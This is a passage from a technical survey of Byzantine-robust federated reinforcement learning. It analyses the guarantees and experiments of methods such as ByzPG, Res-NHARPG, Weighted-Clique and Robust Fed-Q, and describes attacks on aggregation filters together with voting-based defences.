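Jordan and colleagues answer some of these objections with two algorithms, ByzPG, which uses a server, and DecByzPG, which does not. Both require only a bound on the average squared noise, so a few trajectories may give gradient estimates far from the true gradient. Both also work with any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most a constant times α times the average squared distance between honest reports.

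In each round of ByzPG, with probability p, the server requests a large batch of B trajectories from every agent and combines their gradients with the robust rule. Otherwise it samples a small batch itself and corrects its previous estimate, again with importance weights. Jordan and colleagues leave the agents out of the small-batch rounds because, in their analysis, the error from filtering would outweigh the reduction in noise.

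With p = 1/B, the number of trajectories per agent is of order

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt N\,\varepsilon^{3/2}}.$$

Here ε again bounds the squared length of the gradient. Jordan and colleagues use ε to bound the length itself, so its exponents in their paper are twice as large. With no corruption, the speedup is now linear in N.

This count may understate how much the server samples. The theorem allows larger steps as N grows, and larger steps make the small-batch corrections noisier. Only the server samples trajectories for these corrections, so additional agents cannot reduce that noise. The linear speedup therefore seems to require the server's small batch to grow in proportion to N. The server would then sample about 1/ε^(3/2) trajectories in total, as many as one agent learning alone.

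In DecByzPG, which has no server, every agent keeps its own copy of the policy, sends its gradient to all the others and applies the robust rule to the gradients it receives. The agents must still make the same random choice between large and small batches, which they can do by starting the same random number generator from a shared seed.

The agents' copies of the parameters can drift apart because a corrupted agent may send different gradients to different agents. So after each update, the agents exchange parameters several times in a procedure called averaging agreement. Each exchange must at least halve the largest distance between the copies held by a large group of honest agents. The whole procedure must not move the mean of these copies by more than a constant times the largest distance between them at the start.

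A trimmed mean shows how this can work for one parameter. Suppose four honest agents hold 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a corrupted agent sends −10 to two of them and 10 to the other two. Each honest agent drops the lowest and highest of the five values and averages the rest. Those that received −10 get 0.97 and those that received 10 get 1.13, so the spread of the honest agents' values falls from 0.5 to 0.17. A second exchange reduces it to at most 0.06. Trimming is guaranteed to halve the spread only if at most a quarter of the agents are corrupted. Jordan and colleagues make a similar assumption for DecByzPG, that the corrupted fraction α is less than 1/4.

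The agreement step requires many messages. Thirteen agents that exchange parameters 20 times send more than 3,000 copies of the whole policy for each update. Twenty exchanges reduce the spread by a factor of about a million, and the number of exchanges needed grows only with the logarithm of N, B and 1/ε.

Removing the server also weakens the guarantee. Each agent in DecByzPG needs on the order of

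$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt N\,\varepsilon^{3/2}}+\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{N\varepsilon^{2}}+\frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}$$

trajectories. The first two terms are the same as for ByzPG. The last one does not fall as agents join, and it grows as 1/ε², like the requirement for a single agent with the plain policy gradient. If the number of corrupted agents stays fixed while N grows, α shrinks and every term falls. The guarantee covers slightly fewer than all of the honest agents, and it assumes that a corrupted agent cannot alter the parameters it stores between rounds.

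Jordan and colleagues tested DecByzPG on CartPole and LunarLander with three of 13 agents corrupted, the most that α < 1/4 allows. The corrupted agents acted at random, sent large random vectors, or chose reports that cancelled the honest ones in a plain average. DecByzPG learned nearly as fast as plain averaging did with no corrupted agents, and faster than a single agent in every test.

Jordan and colleagues found that random actions barely affected plain averaging, the undefended baseline, on CartPole, but Fan and colleagues found that they prevented it from learning. The first study corrupted 23% of agents and the second 30%, and they used different learning algorithms. Because plain averaging can sometimes withstand random actions on CartPole, withstanding them may be only weak evidence that a defence works.

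### Second derivatives instead of importance weights

Res-NHARPG, by Ganesh and colleagues, does without both importance weights and sampling at the server. Each agent keeps a running average of its gradient estimates, like the momentum in the previous section, but corrects it every time the policy changes. If gₜ is the agent's new estimate at step t, its report is

$$d_t=\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)\Big[d_{t-1}+\hat H_t\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})\Big]+\frac1t\,g_t,$$

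where Ĥₜ estimates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of expected reward. Multiplying it by the change in parameters gives an estimate of the change in the gradient. Unlike plain momentum, this keeps the gradients from older policies up to date.

When the cleaning robot's probability of cleaning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, θ moves from 0 to 0.405. The second derivative is 0 at the start, −0.19 at the end and −0.099 on average. Multiplying the average by 0.405 gives −0.04, the same change in the gradient that FedPG-BR estimated with importance weights. To estimate this average, each agent picks a random point between the old and new parameters and samples a trajectory with the policy at that point. The agent needs no importance weight because the trajectory comes from the same policy whose second derivative it is estimating.

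Each step therefore takes two trajectories per agent, one for the gradient and one for the correction. The agent needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector, which standard software for computing derivatives can provide with little extra computation. It never has to store the Hessian itself, which would have 100 million entries for a policy with 10,000 parameters.

The server combines the reports with an (f, λ)-resilient rule F, as defined in the previous section, and takes a step of fixed length:

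$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t\,\frac{F(d_t^{(1)},\dots,d_t^{(N)})}{\|F(d_t^{(1)},\dots,d_t^{(N)})\|}.$$

Corrupted agents can influence the direction of this step but not its length. In the first section, one false report moved the cleaning robot's parameter by 9.1, while a normalised step of size 1 would have moved it by 1. The fixed length also limits the parameter change that each Hessian correction has to account for. But the server takes a full step even when the combined report is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise, so the step size ηₜ has to shrink, here in proportion to 1/(t + 2).

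### A guarantee on reward

Ganesh and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best policy's expected reward. After T steps, it is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{NT}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log T}{T}}.$$

The first term allows for a policy formula that cannot represent the best behaviour, and more data does not reduce it. If √ε_bias is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, it equals 1. To come within ε of that floor with a rule whose λ is of order f/N, each agent needs about

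$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{f^2}{N}\Big)$$

trajectories, up to logarithms. With 100 agents, ten corrupted ones double the requirement. The speedup stays linear as long as f grows no faster than √N. Here ε measures lost reward, so the bound is not directly comparable with those for FedPG-BR and ByzPG.

The error of a resilient rule depends on the honest agent furthest from the truth, and Ganesh and colleagues bound that agent's error more tightly than Farhadkhani and colleagues did. The earlier analysis bounded it by the sum of all honest agents' errors, which adds a factor of N − f, the number of honest agents. In Res-NHARPG, each agent's error is an average of many bounded, unpredictable terms, so large errors are very unlikely. Ganesh and colleagues use this to replace N − f with its logarithm, which reduces the factor from 90 to about 4.5 when there are 90 honest agents.

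Ganesh and colleagues describe minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean and the mean around the median as optimal. For the last two, λ includes the factor Δ, which grows with the number of parameters. With a large neural network and 100 agents, ten of them corrupted, λ² for the trimmed mean is 4.4, so the bound no longer shows any benefit from joining the federation. The tighter measure by Allouah and colleagues, described in the previous section, reduces λ² for the trimmed mean to the order of α, which is still more than the α² needed for the best rate. For large networks, only minimum-diameter averaging has that rate, but it takes too long to compute in large federations.

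The claim of optimality also depends on a lower bound for a different class of problems. Ganesh and colleagues believe this bound applies to their class too.

A more restrictive assumption concerns the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes affect action probabilities. Its smallest eigenvalue must stay above some positive constant for every θ. For the cleaning robot, this eigenvalue is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cleaning. It equals 0.25 at θ = 0 but only 0.0001 at θ = −9.1, and it approaches zero as θ falls further. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ordinary softmax policies, including the one that got stuck in the first section. It does cover some policies with continuous actions, such as suitably clipped bell-shaped distributions.

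In experiments with three of ten agents corrupted, all six rules from the previous section reached the maximum return of 500 on CartPole within 1,000 trajectories. On InvertedPendulum, some rules did not reach the maximum return of 1,000, but minimum-diameter averaging did under random vectors, random actions and reversed gradients. Random actions were harder to filter out because they change the gradient only indirectly.

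Further tests used random vectors on harder tasks. On balancing a double pendulum, the best return with minimum-diameter averaging exceeded 9,000, while the same algorithm with a plain average stayed below 500. The tests compared Res-NHARPG only with methods that had no defence, so they do not show whether it beats FedPG-BR or ByzPG.

### One environment for all agents

FedPG-BR, ByzPG, DecByzPG and Res-NHARPG all assume that the agents act in identical copies of one environment. Without this assumption, collecting more data can make filtering worse. Suppose cleaning earns one honest robot 1.6 instead of 4, so its true gradient at θ = 0 is 0.4 while the others' is 1. With 100 runs per robot, FedPG-BR's narrow cut-off is 0.78 and the server accepts this robot's report. With 10,000 runs, the cut-off is 0.078 and the server would discard the report almost every time. Res-NHARPG has a related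 problem, because its proof requires the honest reports to converge to the same gradient.

Fan et al. and Ganesh et al. leave differing agents to future work, and most later research addresses either honest differences between agents or corruption, but not both. Among the papers on honest differences, *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows agents to have different environments, rewards and policies. In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026), agents learn a common starting policy that each then adapts with its own gradient step. *FedHPD* (2025) lets agents use different neural networks, but they all share one environment.

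Most work on corrupted agents still assumes that all agents share the same environment. Maity and Mitra's 2026 method also makes this assumption, although it learns Q-functions instead of using policy gradients. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers corrupted links between agents, which can make messages false even when the sender is honest. By contrast, Fang and colleagues tested corrupted agents in a federation where the reward for an action differed between agents. Robust rules that trained a single policy still failed, while their method of voting among several policies withstood the corruption.

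*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) comes closest to handling both differing and corrupted agents in one policy gradient method. Its agents control microgrids, which are small local power networks. The microgrids have different numbers of lines, batteries and neighbours, so the agents choose from different sets of actions. The agents share an encoder, the part of the neural network that turns observations into features, but not the layers that choose actions and estimate values. The server uses a robust rule instead of an average to combine the encoder updates.

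This arrangement removes the need for a common set of actions, but the encoder updates can still differ. A microgrid with unusual equipment may need different features, so its honest update could be as far from the others as a false one.

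## Reducing honest noise before combining value estimates

False reports are hardest to spot when honest reports disagree. Suppose ten cleaning robots estimate the value of cleaning, which is 6.4, and each sends the server a single observation. Honest robots then report 5.6 or 7.2, depending on the battery, so a corrupted robot that always reports 5.6 looks honest. If each honest robot instead reports the average of 10,000 observations, the typical error of its report falls from 0.8 to 0.008. A report of 5.6 then stands out, and a false report can pass for an honest one only if it is within about 0.02 of the true value.

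Averaging also makes the median a better estimate of the mean. The two can be far apart when each report comes from a single run, but averages of many runs fall about equally often above and below the mean, so their median is close to it.

Policy gradient methods can use this idea only to a limited extent, because the gradient changes with the policy and agents need a new batch for each of many small steps. Q-learning can work with far fewer rounds. Each exact application of the Bellman operator multiplies the error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it at least a hundredfold. An agent with 100,000 samples can then use more than 2,000 of them for each report. As with the policy gradient filters, averaging more data helps only if the agents share one environment.

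### Agents with different amounts of data

If the server weights agents by their visit counts, a corrupted agent can gain influence by claiming a million visits. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule called Weighted-Clique that limits how much influence an agent can gain this way.

For each entry of the table, agent i sends its average x̂ᵢ and its number of observations nᵢ. The server finds the (2f + 1)-th largest count, n_cut, and reduces every larger count to that value. Using the clipped counts ñᵢ, it gives each agent the confidence interval

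$$\hat x_i\;\pm\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{\tilde n_i}},$$

where σ measures the noise in one observation and δ is the accepted probability of failure. It then finds the largest group of agents whose intervals all share a point, and averages that group's reports in proportion to their clipped counts.

Suppose seven robots report the value of cleaning and the last two are corrupted. With σ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the server obtains the following.

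| Robot | Claimed visits | Clipped visits | Report | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 6.42 | 6.15 to 6.69 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 6.35 | 6.08 to 6.62 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 6.45 | 6.18 to 6.72 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 6.50 | 6.23 to 6.77 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 6.24 | 5.70 to 6.78 |
| 6 (corrupted) | 1,000,000 | 100 | 6.70 | 6.43 to 6.97 |
| 7 (corrupted) | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.73 to 100.27 |

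The first six intervals all contain the range from 6.43 to 6.62, so the server averages those six reports and gets 6.47. If it weighted all seven by their claimed visits, it would get 53. The average includes the false report of 6.70, but that report is close to the honest ones and has no more weight than robot 2's.

Clipping at the (2f + 1)-th largest count ensures that at least f + 1 honest agents have the full clipped count. With high probability, all honest intervals contain the true value, so the largest group has at least N − f members and leaves out at most f agents. The group therefore includes at least one honest agent with the full count, and any corrupted agent in the group must have an interval that overlaps that agent's. The server can find the group quickly by sorting the interval endpoints.

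Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i\tilde n_i}}+\frac{\sigma f\sqrt{n_{\text{cut}}}}{\sum_i\tilde n_i}.$$

With its constants included, this guarantee allows an error of 0.86 in the example, where the actual error was 0.07. If every agent has n observations, the bound becomes (σ/√n)(1/√N + α), so even the part due to corruption shrinks as agents collect more data. If an attacker could instead corrupt a share α of the individual observations, the error would stay at about σα, however many observations there were. Chen and colleagues point out that the server does better in the first case because it knows which agent each observation came from.

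### Why the largest honest batches are wasted

Robot 1 made 400 visits but was credited with only 100. The bound does not depend on the 2f largest counts, so it stays the same even if some honest agents have unlimited data.

No other rule could avoid this loss. Suppose one of ten robots is corrupted. Eight honest robots have 100 visits each, and the ninth has a billion, so its estimate of the value of cleaning is almost exact. The corrupted robot also claims a billion visits and reports a value 0.03 away from that estimate. The other eight robots' 800 visits give an average with a typical error of 0.8/√800, or about 0.03, which is too large to show reliably which of the two is right. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even if the server knows that the agents with less data are honest. Leaving out constants, the error is at least 1/√n₀, where n₀ is the combined number of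 observations of all honest agents except the f with the most data.

One agent's knowledge of a state–action pair is enough for the whole federation when no agents are corrupted, but with f corrupted agents, Weighted-Clique needs data on the pair from at least 2f + 1 agents to estimate its value.

### Exploring with corrupted agents

Byzan-UCBVI, the first of two algorithms that Chen and colleagues build on Weighted-Clique, learns while the agents explore. The agents act in episodes of L steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The server works backwards from the last step, using Weighted-Clique to estimate the value of each action from the values one step later. It adds the error bound to each estimate as a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions about which the server has little reliable information, which leads the agents to try them.

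All honest agents follow the same policy, so they visit each state–action pair about equally often and clipping wastes little data. An agent requests a new policy when one of its visit counts has doubled since the last update. Each count can double at most log₂E times in E episodes, and the server ignores an agent that makes requests more often than its counts could have doubled, so corrupted agents cannot force endless updates.

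The measure of success is regret, the total reward that honest agents lose during learning by not following the best policy. Dividing the bound on regret by the number of agents and episodes gives an average loss per episode of at most about

$$L^2|S|\sqrt{|A|}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{NE}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt E}\right),$$

up to logarithms. The first term shows a linear speedup, and the second is the cost of corruption. The theorem requires N to be at least 3f + 1. The corrupted agents might send no data, and the server would then need 2f + 1 honest agents.

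The limit of N|S||A|L log₂E updates grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, E, but it can still be large. With 100 agents, ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, it allows more than one update per episode until each agent has completed about 360,000 episodes. In practice there may be far fewer updates, because honest agents with the same policy reach the doubling points at about the same time.

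### Learning from existing records

In some applications the agents cannot explore. A group of hospitals, for example, may have only records of past treatments. Byzan-PEVI learns from such records and subtracts the error bound from each value estimate instead of adding it, so the policy avoids treatments that look good only because few records cover them.

Chen and colleagues compare the result with any fixed policy, such as the best one that the records can support. When α is below 1/3, the learned policy falls short of it by at most about

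$$2L\,p_0+L^2\sqrt{|S|\,\kappa\,\kappa_{\text{even}}}\;\frac{1+\alpha\sqrt N}{\sqrt M},$$

where M is the total number of episodes in the honest records. The other three quantities describe how well those records cover the comparison policy:

- p₀ is the expected number of steps per episode at which the comparison policy reaches a state–action pair that at most 2f honest agents have recorded.
- κ is large if the policy often visits states that are rare in the honest records.
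- κ_even measures how much honest data the server loses by clipping.

Suppose that 10 of 100 hospitals are corrupted. Of the 90 honest hospitals, 89 have each used a treatment once in a given situation, and one has used it 901 times. Clipping leaves only 90 of these 990 observations. κ_even is then 11, and the guarantee for this treatment is the same as if the extra 900 observations did not exist.

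Chen and colleagues' claim that the shortfall vanishes as honest agents collect more data holds only if p₀ falls to zero. p₀ stays positive if only 20 honest hospitals ever see a rare condition, however many patients they treat, because the guarantee requires at least 21. With L = 20, such a condition arising at one step in 5% of episodes adds 2 to the bound, out of a maximum reward of 20.

### One report per round

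Robust Fed-Q, which Maity and Mitra published in September 2026, returns to Q-learning with a discount factor. Drift between the agents' tables would give false reports more room, so the agents do not change the table at all during a round. The server sends out a table Q_k, and a simulator gives each agent H samples of every state–action pair. For each pair, agent i reports

$$d_i(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\max_{a'}Q_k(s'_j,a'),$$

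where s′ⱼ is the next state in sample j. The server combines the reports for each pair with median of means and moves the table part of the way towards the result, with step size η.

Because Q_k stays fixed, every honest report is an unbiased estimate of the same number, (𝒯Q_k)(s,a). Fixing Q_k also reduces the upward error that agents share when each takes the maximum of its own noisy estimates, because agents instead take the maximum over entries of the shared table, which already combines many agents' data.

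The error can be followed from round to round. If e_k is the largest error in the table after k rounds and W is the largest error in the combined reports, then

$$e_{k+1}\le\big(1-\eta(1-\gamma)\big)\,e_k+\eta W.$$

The first term shrinks the old error, and over many rounds the second adds up to at most W/(1−γ). Median of means keeps W to the order of (1/√N + √α)/((1−γ)√H). Maity and Mitra use K rounds, with K about log(NT)/(1−γ), which reduces the starting error by a factor of NT. Each round then has H = T/K samples, and the final error is of order

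$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}}+\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{\sqrt T}\right),$$

up to logarithms. Both terms go to zero as T grows, so with enough data the corrupted agents no longer matter.

With 100 agents, 100,000 samples per agent and γ = 0.9, the number of rounds K is about 160 times a constant. Ten times as many samples would add only about 23 times that constant.

The √α is a weakness because a single corrupted agent, with α = 1/N, already makes the second term as large as the first. The method also needs many agents, because median of means has to succeed for every entry in every round, which takes many buckets. Maity and Mitra tested the method on a problem with ten states, five actions and 25,000 samples per agent. At 95% confidence, their theorem would require about 1,300 agents for that problem, even if none were corrupted.

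The tests used at most 1,000 agents, 10% of them corrupted. With 1,000 agents, the formula gives 1,449 buckets, which is more than the number of agents, so the tests must have used a different number of buckets. Robust Fed-Q still came close to Q\*, and got closer with more agents, while plain averaging made large errors. These results are encouraging, but the theorem does not explain them.

### Trimming instead of median of means

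In October 2026, Maity and Mitra followed this with Robust Async-Fed-Q, which does not need a simulator. Each agent acts in the environment and sees one state–action pair per step, so agents visit a given pair different numbers of times. The table still stays fixed during a round, and at the end each agent reports the average of its observed values of r + γ max Q_k(s′, a′) for each pair, or 0 for any pair it has not visited.

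The server combines the reports with a form of trimmed mean that clips extreme values instead of dropping them. It randomly splits the reports for each pair into two halves. It uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit, with a share ζ of that half beyond each. In the second half, it replaces any report outside these limits with the nearer limit, then takes the average.

The number of rounds is again about log(NT)/(1−γ). Let λ_min be the share of steps that an agent spends on its least visited state–action pair, taking the lowest such share among the agents. If every agent has enough samples to visit every pair often in each round, the final error is at most of order

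$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}NT}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}T}}\right),$$

leaving out logarithms, including a factor of √log(1/α) in the second term. If the rarest pair takes up 0.1% of an agent's steps, a million samples count as only a thousand.

The main improvement is that the corruption term scales with α, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √α. With 1% of agents corrupted, √α is 0.1, while α√log(1/α) is about 0.02. Ignoring constants, Robust Async-Fed-Q would need roughly 20 times fewer samples to reduce the effect of corruption to the same size. The corruption term also stays below the noise term until f reaches about √N, instead of 1.

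This guarantee has a gap too. The trimmed share is

$$\zeta=8\alpha+\frac{24\log(4/\delta')}{N},$$

where δ′ is the accepted probability of failure for one entry in one round. The lower limit is below the upper one only if ζ is less than 1/2, so α must be below 1/16, although the theorem is stated for any α below 1/2. In the problem with ten states and five actions, ζ stays below 1/2 only with more than 900 agents, even if none is corrupted. The theorem asks for just 40, which cannot be enough for the rule as written.

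### Why some loss is unavoidable

Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can make the corruption term smaller than the order of α/√T. Their proof uses an environment with one state and one action, so the only thing to learn is the mean reward. This mean is either μ₁ or μ₂, and the rewards are normally distributed around it with standard deviation R. Each agent may send the server all T of its rewards, so the limit holds even without data compression.

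Let p₁ and p₂ be the probability densities of an honest agent's T rewards in the two cases. If μ₁ and μ₂ are close, the densities overlap almost completely. The proof chooses the means so that the total variation distance between the densities, which is the probability that they do not share, is exactly α/(1−α). In the first case, the corrupted agents send sequences from the region where p₂ exceeds p₁, in proportion to the excess. In the second, they do the reverse. If q₁ and q₂ are the densities of these false reports, then

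$$(1-\alpha)p_1+\alpha q_1=(1-\alpha)\max(p_1,p_2)=(1-\alpha)p_2+\alpha q_2.$$

The server therefore receives reports with the same distribution in both cases. More agents don't help, because each additional report comes from that distribution too.

A standard inequality shows that the means can be at least 2αR/√T apart. The value of the only action is μ/(1−γ), so the two values differ by at least 2αR/((1−γ)√T). In one of the two cases, any estimate the server makes is wrong by at least half that difference with substantial probability. Maity and Mitra state this probability as 1/4, but identical distributions give 1/2.

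For example, with α = 0.1, T = 100 and R = 1, the corrupted agents can hide a difference of 0.028 between the means, even in an infinitely large federation. This is about a quarter of the typical error in one honest agent's average of 100 rewards, which is 0.1.

The main text leaves λ_min out of this lower bound. Maity and Mitra conjecture there that it belongs in the bound and call a proof ongoing work, but an appendix to the same paper already contains the argument. It adds a second action whose rewards are the same in both cases. The agents take the informative action with probability λ_min, which is at most 1/2, so only about λ_min·T of their observations help to tell the cases apart. The corrupted agents can then hide a difference of order

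$$\frac{\alpha R}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}T}}.$$

The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on α, λ_min and T in the same way, up to logarithms, but differ in the effective horizon, which enters as (1−γ)^(−5/2) in the upper bound and (1−γ)^(−1) in the lower bound. For γ = 0.99, these terms differ by a factor of 1,000. The lower bound also uses a slightly different attack model, in which each agent is corrupted with probability α, so α is the expected share of corrupted agents.

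### Tests with thousands of agents

In the main simulations, 2,000 agents learned a value table for 100 states and 50 actions, with γ = 0.7 and rewards of at most 10. Each corrupted agent added 10,000 to its reports. Plain averaging failed even with two corrupted agents (α = 0.001), which together shift every average by 10. This shift compounds over the rounds towards 10/(1−γ) ≈ 33, the largest true value possible with these rewards. In a similar test, Robust Async-Fed-Q had an error of only about 0.01 when 1% of agents were corrupted.

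Maity and Mitra also compared four attacks, each with five corrupted agents out of 2,000. The agents sent extreme values, reversed the honest average, shifted it by one standard deviation, or chose whichever extreme did more harm to each entry. The results were almost identical, but the test was weak because the predicted effect of corruption was only about a tenth of the honest noise (α = 0.0025, compared with 1/√2000 ≈ 0.022). The main simulations went up to α = 0.2, where the formula for ζ gives more than 1, so those runs must have used a different setting.

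When each agent collected 64,000 samples per round instead of 500, the error fell about tenfold, close to the factor of √128 ≈ 11 that the theory suggests. With the total number of samples fixed, the best number of rounds was about 40, because fewer rounds left too much of the starting error and more rounds left too few samples for each report.

Further tests used four small benchmark tasks: crossing a frozen lake, walking beside a cliff, driving a taxi and playing blackjack. With 0.25% of agents corrupted, increasing the number of agents from 1,600 to 4,800 halved the error on the first two tasks and reduced it by about a quarter in the taxi task and a sixth in blackjack. On all four tasks, 4,800 agents with 1% corrupted did better than 1,600 honest ones. These tests show the benefit of more agents and robust aggregation, but they don't show the benefit of averaging before reporting, because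 each agent received just one sample of every state–action pair per round.

### When samples depend on one another

The theory so far treats an agent's samples as independent, but consecutive steps of a trajectory are not. To extend the guarantee, Maity and Mitra have each agent keep only every τ-th step. They choose τ from the mixing time, the number of steps before an agent's position is nearly independent of where it started. The error bound is then the same as for T/τ independent samples.

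They tested this on a ring of six states with two actions, using 1,600 agents, 30 rounds and α = 0.0025. The mixing time was 4 steps, and the theory's formula gave τ = 140. Each agent took 8,400 steps in total. The last column of the table estimates how many of the 12 state–action pairs an agent misses in a typical round, assuming all pairs are equally common.

| Steps kept | Samples per agent | Error | Pairs missed per round |
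|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8,400 | 0.0215 | 0% |
| Every 4th | 2,100 | 0.0565 | 0.2% |
| Every 7th | 1,200 | 0.268 | 3% |
| Every 10th | 840 | 1.396 | 9% |
| Every 140th | 60 | 4.982 | 84% |

Following the theory produced an error more than 200 times as large as using every step did. This is consistent with the theorem, which would require more than 100 million steps per agent here. However, the guarantee covers only the version that follows the theory, which is unsuitable for this little data.

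In a second comparison, each agent kept 2,880 samples in every case. The error was 0.0362 with independent samples, 0.0441 with consecutive steps, and 0.0373 with thinning, which kept only every 140th step. Dependence between samples therefore raised the error by about a fifth. Thinning removed nearly all of that increase, but each agent had to take about 400,000 steps instead of 2,880.

The very large errors probably come from agents reporting 0 for any pair they have not visited. With two samples per round, an honest agent reports 0 for at least ten of the 12 pairs, so most honest reports for any pair are wrongly 0 and pull the trimmed mean toward 0. Weighted-Clique would ignore these reports because it gives no weight to agents with no observations, and its clipping limits the harm from agents that lie about their counts.

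## Attacks aimed at the filters, and defences that vote or check

A robust rule limits how far the combined update can be from the honest mean, but it does not control the direction of the error. Suppose the honest mean is a gradient of length 1 and the rule allows an error of 0.5. If the error only changes the length, the server takes a step between 0.5 and 1.5 long in the right direction, and the policy still improves. If the error goes sideways, the step can point up to 30° away from the honest direction. Late in training, the true gradient is often small compared with the noise in the agents' estimates, so the permitted error can be larger than the gradient, and a corrupted minority can reverse the step without sending extreme updates.

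Fang and colleagues designed the Normalized attack to exploit this. It maximises the angle between the combined updates with and without the attack. Two earlier attacks on federated supervised learning instead try to move the combined update as far as possible, either coordinate by coordinate or in total distance, so part of their effect may be to change its length rather than its direction. A server that always takes steps of the same length, as in Res-NHARPG, is no safer from the Normalized attack, because the attack targets the update's direction.

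### Which rules failed

Fang and colleagues tested the attack with 30 agents, nine of them corrupted, on CartPole, LunarLander and Inverted Pendulum. They compared it with the two earlier attacks and with corrupted agents that sent random vectors or took random actions. The server used a plain average, a trimmed mean, a median, a geometric median, FedPG-BR or FLAME. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards suspicious ones, limits the size of the rest and adds noise to the result.

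When all agents trained a single policy, each of the six rules failed against at least one attack. FedPG-BR was the hardest to defeat, and only the Normalized attack reduced its reward substantially on all three tasks. The table lists the rewards that Fang and colleagues report as numbers rather than in charts. In the last row, the reward without attack is for the plain average.

| Task | Rule | Attack | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
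|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | FedPG-BR | Normalized, all updates known | 500 | 101.4 |
| CartPole | FedPG-BR | Normalized, only corrupted agents' updates known | 500 | 242.6 |
| LunarLander | Median | Normalized | 219.3 | −33.3 |
| Inverted Pendulum | Trimmed mean | Random actions | 1,000 | 152.7 |

The last row shows that a filter can fail without a clever attacker. The corrupted agents only had to act at random while collecting data, as a broken controller might.

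The Normalized attack requires more knowledge. Even in its weaker version, the attacker must know which rule the server uses, a limitation Fang and colleagues acknowledge. The attack also worked when it began halfway through single-policy training.

FedPG-BR's failure is consistent with its theorem, which guarantees only a small gradient. The theorem also does not cover the tighter filter that Fang and colleagues used in their tests, as did Fan and colleagues.

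### Several policies and a vote

As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the agents into K separate groups using a fixed function of each agent's ID. Each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule and exchanges no updates with the other groups. At deployment, each policy selects an action for the current state, and the agent takes the most common one. If there is a tie, it takes the tied action with the lowest number.

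A corrupted agent can spoil only its own group's policy, so it controls at most one vote. At worst, it takes that vote from the leading action and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Suppose that, without corruption, action x would get the most votes in state s and action y would come second, with v(s,x) and v(s,y) votes. Then x still wins as long as the number of corrupted agents satisfies

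$$f\;\le\;\Big\lfloor\frac{v(s,x)-v(s,y)-\mathbf{1}\{y<x\}}{2}\Big\rfloor,$$

where the last term in the numerator is 1 if y would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With five groups and two possible actions, this gives the following limits.

| Vote without corruption | Corrupted agents the decision can withstand |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 |
| 4–1 | 1 |
| 3–2 | 0 |

The guarantee, or certificate, holds for any attack, even one that takes complete control of a group's policy. The server cannot observe how the vote would have gone without corruption, but it can infer the winner from the observed vote if the margin is large enough. For example, if the observed vote is 5–0 and at most two agents are corrupted, at least three votes came from clean groups, so the same action would have won without corruption.

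The certificate guarantees which action wins the vote, but that action may be a poor one. If no group of cleaning robots has cleaned often enough to discover the reward, all five policies may vote to wait, and the certificate then guarantees the wrong action.

The certificate also covers only one state at a time. A CartPole run can last 500 steps, so if close votes leave 1% of decisions unprotected, an attack could change about five of them in a full run. A single changed action puts the pole in a state it might never have reached otherwise, so later certificates no longer ensure that the run ends as it would have without the attack.

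For continuous actions, the method uses the geometric median of the proposals instead of a vote. Let w be the largest distance between any policy's proposal and the combined action when no agent is corrupted. If f is less than K/2, corrupted agents can move the combined action by at most

$$\frac{2w\,(K-f)}{K-2f}.$$

With five groups, the bound is about 2.7w for one corrupted agent and 6w for two. This bound is loose for Inverted Pendulum, where the action is a single force and the geometric median is the ordinary median. With two of five groups corrupted, the median stays between the lowest and highest clean proposals, so it moves by at most w.

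Fang and colleagues also tried combining the proposed forces with a plain average or a trimmed mean, and both left the system open to attack. They suggest that the trimmed mean failed because it filters each coordinate separately, but a single force has only one coordinate. It more likely failed because it trimmed too few values.

### The price of small groups

With 30 agents in five equal groups, each group's policy learns from six agents instead of 30. Its sampling error is about 2.2 (√5) times as large, so each agent needs about five times as many samples to make the policy as accurate as one shared by all 30.

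Voting recovers some of this loss. If there are two actions and each of five policies independently chooses the better one in 80% of states, the majority is right in 94% of states. But the certificate covers two corrupted agents only when the vote is unanimous, which happens in 33% of states. It covers one agent in 42% of states and none in 26%.

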